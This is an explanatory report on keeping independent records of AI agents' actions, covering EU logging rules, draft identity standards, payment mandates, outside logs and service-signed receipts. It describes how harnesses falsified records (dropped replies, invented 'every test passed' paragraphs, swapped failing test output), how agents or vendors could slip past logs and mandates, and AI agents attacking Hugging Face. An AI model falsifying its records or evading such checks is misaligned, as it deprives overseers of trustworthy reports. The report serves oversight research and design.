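When an AI agent acts on someone else's computers, the owner's records may reveal it before the operator's do. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attributed the attack to its own AI agents.

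A victim's log can generally show which requests arrived and what they touched, but it may contain only network addresses and account names, which don't identify an AI agent. To connect the requests with a particular agent, someone usually has to start from the victim's log and compare it with the operator's records.

The other incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI agents acted on the portal in June 2026, but their activity was not discovered until August. As with any detective control, an outside log doesn't help until someone reads it, and the owner of a busy website may have no reason to pick out a few unusual visitors.

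Without waiting for a complaint, a company could compare its agents' outgoing connections each day with a list of the services they are supposed to use, and investigate any connection to a service not on the list. Staff who don't run the agents should keep the record of connections, and the agents should not be able to edit it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for some AI systems, but it doesn't require a matching record from anyone else. Article 12 says that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) gives a similar duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *VAP Framework* (2026),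 a proposal for technical standards on such records.

If an agent's provider and deployer are different companies, both may hold logs. But if the same system generated both sets, they are copies of one record. Comparing them could reveal that someone had edited one, but not that the system had failed to record an action.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The first group includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

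Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and the wholesaler's purchasing agent probably wouldn't qualify.

### Draft standards for logs and identity

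The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Zhao reports that it was at the final-draft stage in September 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows the resulting European standards can then be legally presumed to comply with the Act.

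The comment draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) allows the logging software to be part of the AI system or separate from it. Its general rules don't require an outsider to write the log. The company chooses which events to log based on risk and must explain its criteria. The purchasing agent's harness could therefore write the only log, and that log could still meet those rules. The draft also has a clause on third-party access, but access alone wouldn't reveal events missing from the log.

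The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft on AI agent identity called *AI Identity Management System*. A co-author writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the draft's core idea is to treat AI agents as workloads, meaning running software, and reuse existing identity standards. *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2, says that the March 2026 version requires each agent to have exactly one identifier.

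If the agent had connected to the gateway under its own identifier that no employee could use, the gateway's log would have shown whether the agent sent the fourth email. This works only if the agent can't also use an employee's password.

The draft also requires a confirmation in the agent's interface to correspond to a grant from the authorisation server, so a system other than the agent records approvals. However, the operator may run that server, and the draft doesn't require anyone else to record the actions that follow.

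The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so an entry might show that the agent asked to send an email but not to whom. Zhao proposes adding these details and naming a second writer, such as a gateway, for every class of consequential action. The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

*VAP Framework* noted in January 2026 that no finished IETF standard directly covered the AI Act's logging requirements. Another proposal, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would let systems send audit information with web requests. If both sides logged the same reference number from that information, a checker could match their entries more easily than for tx-31.

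### Mandates for payments

A bank records that a payment left an account but not whether the account holder wanted that purchase. AP2, a technical specification for AI agents that shop, adds a signed record of the buyer's approval, called a *mandate*.

Suppose the wholesaler's owner wants to approve the purchase of ten refrigerators herself. The supplier signs a description of the order, and the agent's software prepares two mandates, one for the order's contents and one for the payment. Ordinary software, without a language model, shows the owner both mandates, and she signs them. The supplier checks the first mandate and the payment companies check the second. The supplier and the payment processor each send back a receipt.

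If the owner is away, she can sign limits in advance, such as ten refrigerators at no more than $600 each by Friday. The signed document also contains the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature. The agent signs the final order with its private key, and the supplier checks that the order is within the limits. The agent can't raise the $600 limit without invalidating the owner's signature, but it can choose an expensive supplier that charges $599.

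In a dispute, the supplier may be able to produce the mandate and receipt for the order, and the payment companies may have those for the payment, so the owner may not have to rely on the agent's copies. UCP, a shopping protocol that AP2 works with, requires the signed order mandate to include the merchant's own authorisation, which makes it harder for either side to claim later that it had agreed to a different order.

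Unlike the logging rules, AP2 requires records from other parties when the supplier, the payment companies and the agent's operator are separate. But it allows one company to fill several or all of these roles, which could then write every record except the owner's signature. AP2 does not specify how long each party must keep its records or how a checker would obtain them.

An agent might also try to use the owner's approval for ten refrigerators to buy ten from each of two suppliers. AP2 forbids this, but each supplier sees only its own sale and could conclude that the order is within the limits. A payment company that handled both purchases could notice the duplication more easily.

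AP2 covers only purchases that go through it. If the agent has also saved the company's card number, it could buy something from an ordinary online shop without a mandate. The owner can check for this by comparing the card statement with the mandates and asking about any payment that has no matching mandate.

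## When the AI agent's side writes the only record

The wholesaler's purchasing agent does some work that no bank, supplier or website records. For example, it might rewrite a price list on the company's own computer. The harness's log is then the only record of what the agent did. The owner can add a second record, but it will help only if the agent's side doesn't control it too.

### How one side comes to hold both records

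A developer might add an "audit log" next to the ordinary one, but if the harness writes both, they will always agree. An action missing from one will be missing from the other, just as the order system copied the false customer's $6,000 into both the subledger and the control account.

An agent may also have the password to a record that someone else keeps. If the IT staff log the agent's actions in their own database but the password is in a settings file on the computer where the agent runs, an agent that can run commands can read the file and write to the database. Dai and colleagues, who tested the hash chains on 28 false records, found a similar weakness in their own set-up. The harness inherited the login for their second record, so it could have added entries under another program's name, though it could not change or delete any. None of the five harnesses they tested did this. In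 later runs they gave each program its own login and had the database reject entries made under another program's name.

AI agents may have written the software that keeps the second record. Suppose the IT staff run the mail gateway and the purchasing agent has no password for it, but a copy of the agent's model wrote the gateway's logging code. If that code skips emails with more than one recipient, the gateway's log will omit them, and so will the harness's log if the model made the same mistake there. The model could leave such a gap by accident or on purpose.

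At least one company has built software this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests, the dashboards and the code that records what the product does while it runs. Over five months, a small team of engineers produced about a million lines by giving Codex instructions. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing.

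Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate logging software from other code, but it is reasonable to infer that Claude wrote some of the software that records its actions.

The owner can test a gateway without reading its code by sending a variety of emails through it and checking that each one appears in the log. This would expose a gap that affects many emails, but it could easily miss one that affects only emails with unusually large attachments.

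Finally, another copy of the same model may do the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Anthropic describes those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. The estimate is evidence that Claude can find errors people overlook, but it doesn't measure how many of its own errors Claude would find.

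Two copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so *c* in the formula for records that fail together is likely to be higher for them than for two unrelated checkers. They may also share a reason to accept a false figure. In AccountingBench, the model that posted the entries also judged whether they reconciled.

### What sixteen frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software that runs AI agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the framework only adds to, and one of these had a checksum, but the framework computes the checksum itself. The other thirteen had no such log.

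A language model did the reading and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Two people checked a sample of the first model's verdicts on other properties of the frameworks and agreed with 26 of 33. That was just short of the 80% the researchers had required, so they drew no conclusions about those properties. They also left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

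A seal can't make up for the lack of an independent record, as the same-records lemma implies. In 14 of the 28 false records, the harness had left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it had added a paragraph, attributed to the model, reporting that every test had passed. The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 because it covered only what the harness had written.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody falsifies them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for fixing software bugs, accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing some tool calls on 19 of 28 ordinary runs. In total, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing. SWE-agent had refused 21 of these because they came in a batch and 14 because they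 contained a setting it doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

Leaving out the refused calls hides what the model tried to do, which matters to someone investigating whether an agent attempted something forbidden. It doesn't hide any change to a file, because those calls never ran. Across 365 unaltered records from the five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Each of the 33 looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept another log outside the harness.

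### What a careful reader can tell

An owner with only the harness's record might ask an expert, or another model, to read it closely. To test this, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses do fourteen programming tasks twice each, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Each task contained a fault for the agent to fix. Three models then read the records and named the fault. The researchers also gave these three models the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the final code changes, both of which the researchers had produced themselves.

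The researchers also altered copies of 115 records, each in one place, by deleting an entry, adding one, or changing one (for example, reporting a failed test as passed). They refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, did little better than chance at picking the altered one. Readers then saw one version at a time and said whether it was altered.

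| Reader | Named the fault correctly | Called an altered record altered | Called an untouched record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records helped models understand the fault, since models that saw only the final code named it in 17% of runs or fewer. But Claude, the best reader, noticed only about half of the alterations. Gemini noticed more because it flagged so many records as altered, including two in five of the untouched ones.

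The usefulness of a reader's warning depends on how common false records are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are false. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about 24 of them, along with 49 honest records. Gemini would flag about 43 false records and 396 honest ones. With either model, an owner who investigated every flag would spend most of her time on honest records.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the records from the hash-chain test were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude doubted all 14 records that contained the invented paragraph, while DeepSeek doubted 11, the same share as for the honest ones. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented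 paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether they rested on anything besides what the agent had written. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as doing so, but a mechanical check put the figure at 69%. Gemini marked 96% against the check's 41%, and DeepSeek 94% against 48%. Even the check's figures overstate the independent evidence, because they count tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness.

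Claude had also been the agent in these runs, which might have helped it read them. It named the fault in 83% of runs where DeepSeek was the agent and 88% where GPT-5.5 was, so any advantage was modest. DeepSeek did worse on its own runs than on Claude's. These figures are about finding faults in code and don't show whether a model would report a copy of itself for misconduct.

### A log outside the harness

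The researchers' remedy was an *outside log*, a record of the agent's run kept by a process that the harness does not control. To be useful, a harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer or other systems around it, and the researchers recorded both.

On the model side, a relay program copied every message before sending it on. On the other side, a monitoring program logged each program that started and each file that changed. The table shows a short run in which the agent tests and corrects some code.

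| Step | Log of traffic with the model | Log of actions on the computer | Harness's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks to run the tests | The request | | The request |
| The harness runs them | | The test program, and whether it ended in an error | |
| The harness sends the output to the model | The output | | The output |
| The model proposes a correction | The proposal | | The proposal |
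| The harness edits the file | | The changed file | |

The outside log is append-only and hash-chained, and a public timestamping service dates its latest entry. Another program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so comparing the two exposes later edits.

After the run, a program compares the harness's record with the log of model traffic. It splits both into units, each consisting of one piece of text from the model, the contents of one tool call, or the output of one tool. It then checks each set of units against the other, as an accountant does with sales and shipments. A unit found only in the traffic log is an omission from the harness's record, and a unit found only in the harness's record is an invention or an altered entry.

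Suppose the purchasing agent's record contains a sentence in which the model reports checking three other suppliers' prices. The relay would have copied that sentence if the model had sent it, so if the relay has no copy, the harness's side added it. If the relay has a copy, the owner knows the model made the claim, but not whether it checked any prices.

Some differences are harmless, so the program needs a list of exemptions, much as an accountant allows for deposits in transit. For instance, when a run ends, the harness may save the last tool's output without sending it back to the model, so the output is in the harness's record but not in the model traffic. The researchers defined each exemption by where an entry sits in the record and how it relates to other entries. They dropped a draft exemption based on the wording of a harness's error messages because a harness could include the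 same words in a false entry.

### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison found all 28 false records that had passed hash-chain verification. The researchers then ran it on records altered like the ones they had shown to the readers.

| Runs | When the researchers fixed the rules | Alterations found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | Before reading the records, except for some exemptions | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without the later exemptions |
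| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two other harnesses | The same rules, unchanged | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek test, the comparison found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 changed entries and 43 of 44 omissions. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 honest records. Most of these false alarms came from the final tool output, which the researchers had exempted for one harness but not yet for two others. Adding exemptions after reading the records cut the number to one, but almost any checker can reach a low false-alarm rate if exemptions are added for the false alarms it has already raised.

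The first GPT-5.5 test removed this doubt because the researchers had fixed every rule and exemption before any of its records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 honest records. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also found gaps in 15 of the honest records, where SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls.

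A program that rarely raised an alarm would also pass this test, so the researchers compared 199 honest records with the outside log of a different run. The program being tested flagged all 199. The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to get false entries past them. The model succeeded only by a method that a later change to the rules blocked.

The exemptions explain some of the misses. In one GPT-5.5 record, the researchers had changed "failed" to "passed" in the final tool output. The harness never sent that output to the model, so the traffic log had no copy to check it against, and the difference was exempt. The log of actions could still show that the test program had ended in an error, but not the text of its output.

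Giving the outside log to the three models in the first experiment changed how often they named the fault by at most two percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether the log helped models notice alterations. They used the program to detect alterations, since it doesn't depend on a reader's judgment about which parts of a record to trust.

### Why the log needs both places

The traffic log can contain a false statement if the harness gives the model the same false information it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that replaced a failing test's output with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. The harness's record and the traffic log then agreed.

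The log of actions showed that the test program had ended in an error. Checking how the program ended flagged all 11 runs in which the harness had reported a false result and none of 14 ordinary runs. In three other runs, the harness had no failing result to replace.

The false result also misled Claude when it read the records. The agent failed to fix the fault in two of the runs, and Claude correctly said so for both when it read only the harness's record. When it also had the outside log, which contained the harness's false result, it said that the agent had fixed the fault both times. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern.

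A log of actions alone would miss the tool calls that SWE-agent refused, which never started a program and so appeared only in the traffic log. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents do more than their users asked, found a related gap when it watched only typed commands. This missed the agent's built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, which don't use the command line. The test therefore also collects the agent's own event stream and compares the files before and after each run. The file comparison is the more independent of the two additions, because the event stream comes from the agent's side.

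### The model provider's copies

The *operator*, whoever runs the agent, usually runs the outside log too. An operator who wanted to hide something could rewrite both the harness's record and the outside log, then recompute the hashes so that the two records still agree. The latest public timestamp might expose the change, but only if someone had kept it.

The company that hosts the model, its *provider*, may keep its own copy of every call, which the operator can't edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each was identical to the outside log's copy, and running the comparison on the provider's copies gave the same findings for every run. The match also gave the researchers independent evidence that the outside log's code, which they had written with AI coding assistants and reviewed themselves, had recorded the calls correctly.

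They looked up each copy by its call identifier. An auditor who did the same with identifiers from the operator would learn that the listed calls were genuine, but not whether the operator had left any out. To check for omissions, the auditor would need the provider's complete list of calls for the account, or at least a count from the provider's bill.

The copies may also be incomplete. The provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one of the two harnesses that the researchers added later, and 234 of 316 for the other. Unlike the other three, these harnesses received the model's replies piece by piece. The provider also doesn't see what the harness does on the operator's computer, so its copies couldn't have exposed the falsified test results.

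The provider may also be the party under examination. In July's attack on Hugging Face, the agents belonged to OpenAI. If an AI company runs its own model in its own harness and investigates an incident itself, its stored copies of the calls also come from the agent's side. The attacked system's log is then better evidence because another organisation keeps it.

### Limits of the outside log

The researchers tested five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and limited each run to seven minutes. A purchasing agent that works for weeks would produce much longer records and more kinds of harmless difference, which the exemptions needed for these five harnesses may not cover. Each new harness format also needs its own rules.

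A programming agent mostly changes files on its own computer, where a monitoring program can see them, but the purchasing agent mostly acts on other companies' systems. If it ordered ten refrigerators, the log of actions might show that it had contacted a supplier's website but not what it had ordered. The traffic log might contain the order details, but it would show only the model's requests and the harness's replies, not what the supplier received.

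Laboratory tests can avoid this problem. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes evidence only from sources the agents can't manipulate. This is possible because the agents reach only imitation services, through tools that the test supplies, and the test logs every call. A company whose agent deals with real suppliers controls only its own side of the exchange.

The comparison also covered only the model traffic in the outside log, not the list of programs and file changes, because the harness's record has no matching entries for those. If the harness ran a command that the model hadn't requested, the outside log would contain it, but the automatic comparison would not report it. To find it, someone would have to look for programs that no tool call explained.

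The independent log can fail too. One run's record contained 4.5 million encoded null characters, which crashed both the program that copied the harness's record and the program that kept the independent log. The researchers repaired the programs and rebuilt the log from files on disk. Both programs came from the same team and failed on the same input, which is the kind of shared failure that *c* represents.

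Building and running the system is a smaller obstacle. It took about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each format, and the relay delayed a typical model call by about a thousandth of a second. The outside log, as the researchers stored it, took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

The study's strongest assumption is that the operator is honest. The researchers were the only operator, and they ran the harnesses, the outside log and the comparison. Their safeguards prevented the harness from getting around the log but did not restrain the researchers themselves. During the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the relay, and its login couldn't write entries in the other program's name.

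Under that assumption, the outside log suits a company checking its own agent better than a customer checking a vendor's agent. Suppose the wholesaler rents its purchasing agent from a vendor that also runs the outside log. If the vendor deleted an order from both records, the records would still match, and the owner might first learn of the order when the supplier's invoice arrived.

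## Receipts signed by the service an AI agent calls

A supplier has a record of an order from the moment it arrives, even if the vendor that runs the purchasing agent deletes the order from its own logs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the supplier share that record at once as a *receipt*, a signed statement of one action by an AI agent. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs what it observed, encrypts the statement so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The owner can retrieve the receipt without going through the vendor.

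### One order through Sello

Suppose the agent orders ten refrigerators at $600 each from a supplier that uses Sello.

Before this, the owner has created a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with her *public key*, but only her *private key* can decrypt it. The agent carries a *token*, a short file showing that it is allowed to act for her. The token's issuer puts her public key in the file and signs it. If the agent replaced her key, the signature would no longer match and the supplier would reject the token.

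The supplier checks the token, processes the order and writes the receipt. The receipt gives the type of action, the time, whether the order succeeded, and hashes of the agent's request and the supplier's reply. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the result with its own private key. The agent and the vendor can't read the receipt without the owner's private key or forge one without the supplier's, and they have neither.

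The supplier then sends the receipt to an append-only log named in the token. The log arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one *root* hash remains. Changing any entry would change the root. Outside organisations called witnesses also sign each root, which stops the log's operator from replacing it without being noticed. To prove that a receipt is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, which anyone can combine with the receipt to recompute the root.

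Later, the owner hashes her copy of the token and asks the log for every receipt labelled with that hash. She checks each receipt's proof against the signed root, looks up the supplier's public key in a register of services, uses it to verify the signature, and decrypts the contents.

The decrypted receipt won't mention refrigerators or $600 unless the supplier added those details in an optional field. But she can hash the order in the vendor's log and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the agent paid $620 each and the vendor changed the log to $600, the hashes will differ, and she can ask the supplier for the original order.

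The search also depends on who issues the tokens. Figuera assumes that an attacker doesn't have the owner's private key or the services' signing keys, but doesn't include the issuer's key in that assumption. A vendor that could issue tokens could give the agent a second one containing a different public key. The supplier would still post receipts for orders placed with the second token, but the owner wouldn't find them by searching for the first.

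### Receipts and bank confirmations

A receipt is like a bank's reply to an auditor because an outsider who took part in the transaction describes it, and the description reaches the checker without passing through the party being checked.

The register of services serves the same purpose as the auditor's address check. If the vendor could list its own key under the supplier's name, the vendor could sign false receipts, much as Wasendorf filled in the confirmations that reached his post office box. In the first version of Sello, the register is a single file that one organisation signs, which Figuera calls a placeholder.

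Services send receipts unprompted, so the agent's owner can't tell a missing receipt from an order that was never placed. An auditor who asks a bank to confirm a balance knows when the bank hasn't replied. The balance would also be wrong if it left out a withdrawal. Receipts describe separate actions, with no total to show that one is missing.

### What the receipts cost

Figuera measured the size and processing time of receipts on an Apple laptop. A receipt takes up 467 bytes however large the order is, because it contains hashes instead of the order itself. Creating one typically took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28 milliseconds. A service that answers 1,000 calls a second would therefore use 0.45 seconds of processor time every second to create receipts. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

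These tests used a mock log inside the same program, so the figures leave out the time needed to reach a public log over the network. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. But if the service crashed between the two steps, it could lose the receipt for an order that went through.

### Who holds the signing key

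Other designs for signed records put the key in different hands, and the value of a signature depends on who holds it.

| Who signs | What a valid signature shows | How the record can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | The holder of the agent's key gave this account | The agent signs a false account or signs nothing |
| The harness, or a program beside it | That program recorded this request and result | Whoever controls the computer changes the result before the program records it |
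| A proxy, a gateway that the operator runs | The proxy handled this request and allowed or refused it | The operator signs a false record, or the agent bypasses the proxy |
| The service that receives the call | The holder of the service's key reports this request and reply | The service signs nothing or lies for the operator |

The IETF draft *XAIP Receipts* (2026) defines a format in which the agent that ran the tool signs the receipt, and the party that delegated the call then signs the same text. The signatures show that both parties agreed to the account, but neither party is the supplier.

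*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) moves the signing key from the agent to a small service beside the harness. A wrapper hashes each tool call and its result, and the service signs the hashes. Gupta claims that the agent cannot act undetected because every valid call must pass through the wrapper. But the service signs whatever result the wrapper receives. If an altered harness like Dai and colleagues' replaced a failed test result with a passing one before the wrapper received it, the signature would still verify.

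The evidence for Gupta's design is also weak. Signed receipts let the researchers reconstruct the full sequence of actions in only 85% of test episodes. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much the design cut detection time compared with ordinary log monitoring. The reduction is 12.4% in the text but about 45% in the accompanying table, where the time drops from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds.

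Signing on the agent's side can still help when the checker trusts the software that records the run. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim in an agent's answer to the source and the run that produced it. Its checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a claim, source or run from elsewhere. The paper assumes the recorder is trustworthy, so the test doesn't cover a vendor that falsifies the recording.

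*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt that records whether a proxy allowed a request. Farley warns that everything in the receipt is only the signer's assertion, even where it names someone else as the source. If a proxy's receipt states that the wholesaler's owner approved an order, his rules let a checker treat this as independent evidence only if the owner also signed that claim. The checker must get the owner's public key from somewhere other than the receipt and establish that the proxy's operator doesn't control the key.

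Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, points out that someone can also delete the latest receipts from a signed list and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. If a vendor deletes the last two of 40 receipts, the other 38 look complete. An outsider who holds a checkpoint can expose the deletion. A witness does this for Halo-record, an open-source logging package described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026).

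A vendor could also carry out a call and never sign a record of it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) addresses this by requiring the vendor's software to sign a description of each call, and the customer's software to store it, before the call can run. The customer then has evidence of the call even if the later record never arrives. This covers only calls that go through that software.

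A log that mixes several kinds of evidence should keep them distinguishable. *PCM* (2026) gives a tool's result one grade if the agent reported it and another if a separate program or gateway ran the call and reported the result. The same signer signs both, so without the grade a reader could give them equal weight.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that the receiving service does not sign in any of them. But he also writes that in one of them, Signet, the server running the tool signs its replies with its own key, which contradicts his conclusion. According to Sello's documentation, Signet keeps those receipts in storage that the operator controls. The server's signature would then prevent forgery, but the operator could still delete the receipts.

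### Actions that leave no receipt

Nobody signs a receipt when the agent orders from a supplier that doesn't use Sello, or when it edits a price list on the vendor's computer. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation. By the same-records lemma, no number of valid receipts can support the claim that the agent placed no other orders.

The design doesn't cover break-ins either, because a service issues a receipt only to an agent that presents a valid token. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Help Net Security that July's attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over five days and that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Receipts would have been useful there, but an intruder has no reason to present a token that can be traced to its owner.

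Figuera proposes a *heartbeat* as a remedy. The token would name a few services that must send receipts at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent calls them. If the heartbeats stopped, the owner would know that something had blocked them. Figuera has only sketched this idea. He acknowledges that the operator could drop the heartbeats, and suggests sending some directly to the owner as a partial fix.

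Even if every heartbeat arrived, the owner would know only that receipts from the named services could get through. The agent could still order from another supplier, and the heartbeats wouldn't reveal it. To prevent orders without receipts, the owner could have a gateway block every supplier that doesn't issue them, provided the agent could reach suppliers only through that gateway.

Receipts are better for detecting invented actions. If the vendor's log lists an order from a participating supplier but a search finds no receipt, then the log is wrong, the supplier failed to post the receipt, or the search missed it. Figuera suggests comparing the two records automatically but lists this as future work.

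### When the log returns only some receipts

If the supplier posts 20 receipts for the owner's agent and the log returns only ten, all ten pass every check and she has no sign that the others exist. The Merkle tree proves that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt matching her search.

The log's operator may have withheld the other ten, or its search index may never have included them. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index every field someone might want to search by. The owner may also have searched the wrong log.

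Figuera gives three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a given entry, which would at least give the owner evidence against the log if the statement were false. The owner could also download the whole log, recompute the root from its entries and search them herself. At 467 bytes each, 100 million receipts would take up about 47 gigabytes, which a company could manage but is a lot of work to check one agent. Or services could post every receipt to several logs, so that a receipt would be hidden only if all of them omitted it. Logs that relied on the same search index might still miss the same receipt.

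Sello's first version guarantees none of these. Its tool for searching Rekor finds receipts but doesn't prove that it has found them all. The protocol includes witnesses' signatures, but they protect the log's contents, not the completeness of an answer. The documentation for version 0.1.15 lists checking proofs from the live Rekor log as future work, along with a production system for establishing services' identities.

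### Services that lie

A supplier that colludes with the vendor can sign a receipt for an order that never happened. Figuera notes that genuine actions often involve several services. An order for ten refrigerators, for example, should also produce receipts from the payment company and the carrier, so a receipt from the supplier alone would look suspicious. He calls this an extra defence and hasn't worked out rules for it.

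He also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. That isn't enough if the honest service had no part in the action. For example, if the agent gives the wholesaler's customer data to a dishonest supplier for free, an honest bank can't reveal this because it never handled the transfer.

A supplier can make one real order look like two by signing a second receipt for it later, because Sello merges receipts only when several details match, including the time down to the second. To catch this, the owner would have to notice that the extra order had no matching payment or delivery.

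### Why a supplier would take part

Figuera argues that no service would issue receipts in 2026, and he put adoption at zero in May. The supplier already has its own order records, and the receipt mostly helps another company's customer check software the supplier didn't make. The supplier might also worry that a signed statement could be used against it in a dispute. The log hides a receipt's contents but shows which service signed it, so competitors could count the supplier's orders from AI agents.

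He suggests three things that could change this. The first is regulation, and he cites the logging duties in the EU AI Act. But those duties don't apply yet, and they fall on an AI system's provider and deployer, so they wouldn't require a refrigerator supplier that merely receives an order to sign anything.

The second is for services that issue receipts to charge more, which requires customers who value receipts enough to pay for them. The third is to pay a service only if it issues a receipt.

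A Python version of Sello, released by June, lets a developer add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, sets out the IETF's standard format for the log's proofs. Neither development since May shows that services have adopted Sello.

Much of the industry's effort has gone into signing records on the agent's side. In August, the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification for records backed by hardware that shields a running program from the cloud company's administrators. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Microsoft support it and that developers downloaded its software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks. Such a record could show a customer which software the vendor ran and which policies applied, but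 the supplier still signs nothing.

Kuan says vendors would adopt his log because "it closes deals". A vendor that can show a checkable log may win the wholesaler as a customer. The supplier has no comparable reason to sign receipts unless the wholesaler makes them a condition of its orders.

The closest thing to receiver signing in payments is an optional extension to x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. With the extension, described in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the seller's server signs an offer stating the price and, once the buyer has paid, a receipt with the web address, the buyer's wallet address and the time. The page lists reputation and disputes among the reasons to use the extension but gives no figures on how many sellers use it.

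The receipt goes back to the software that paid, which for an AI agent is on the agent's side, and x402 doesn't require a public log. A vendor could throw the receipt away. But if the payment went over a public blockchain, the owner could list every payment from the agent's wallet and ask the vendor for the receipt for each one. By default the receipt omits the transaction's identifier, so the owner would have to match receipts to payments by wallet and time, and two purchases made seconds apart could be hard to tell apart.
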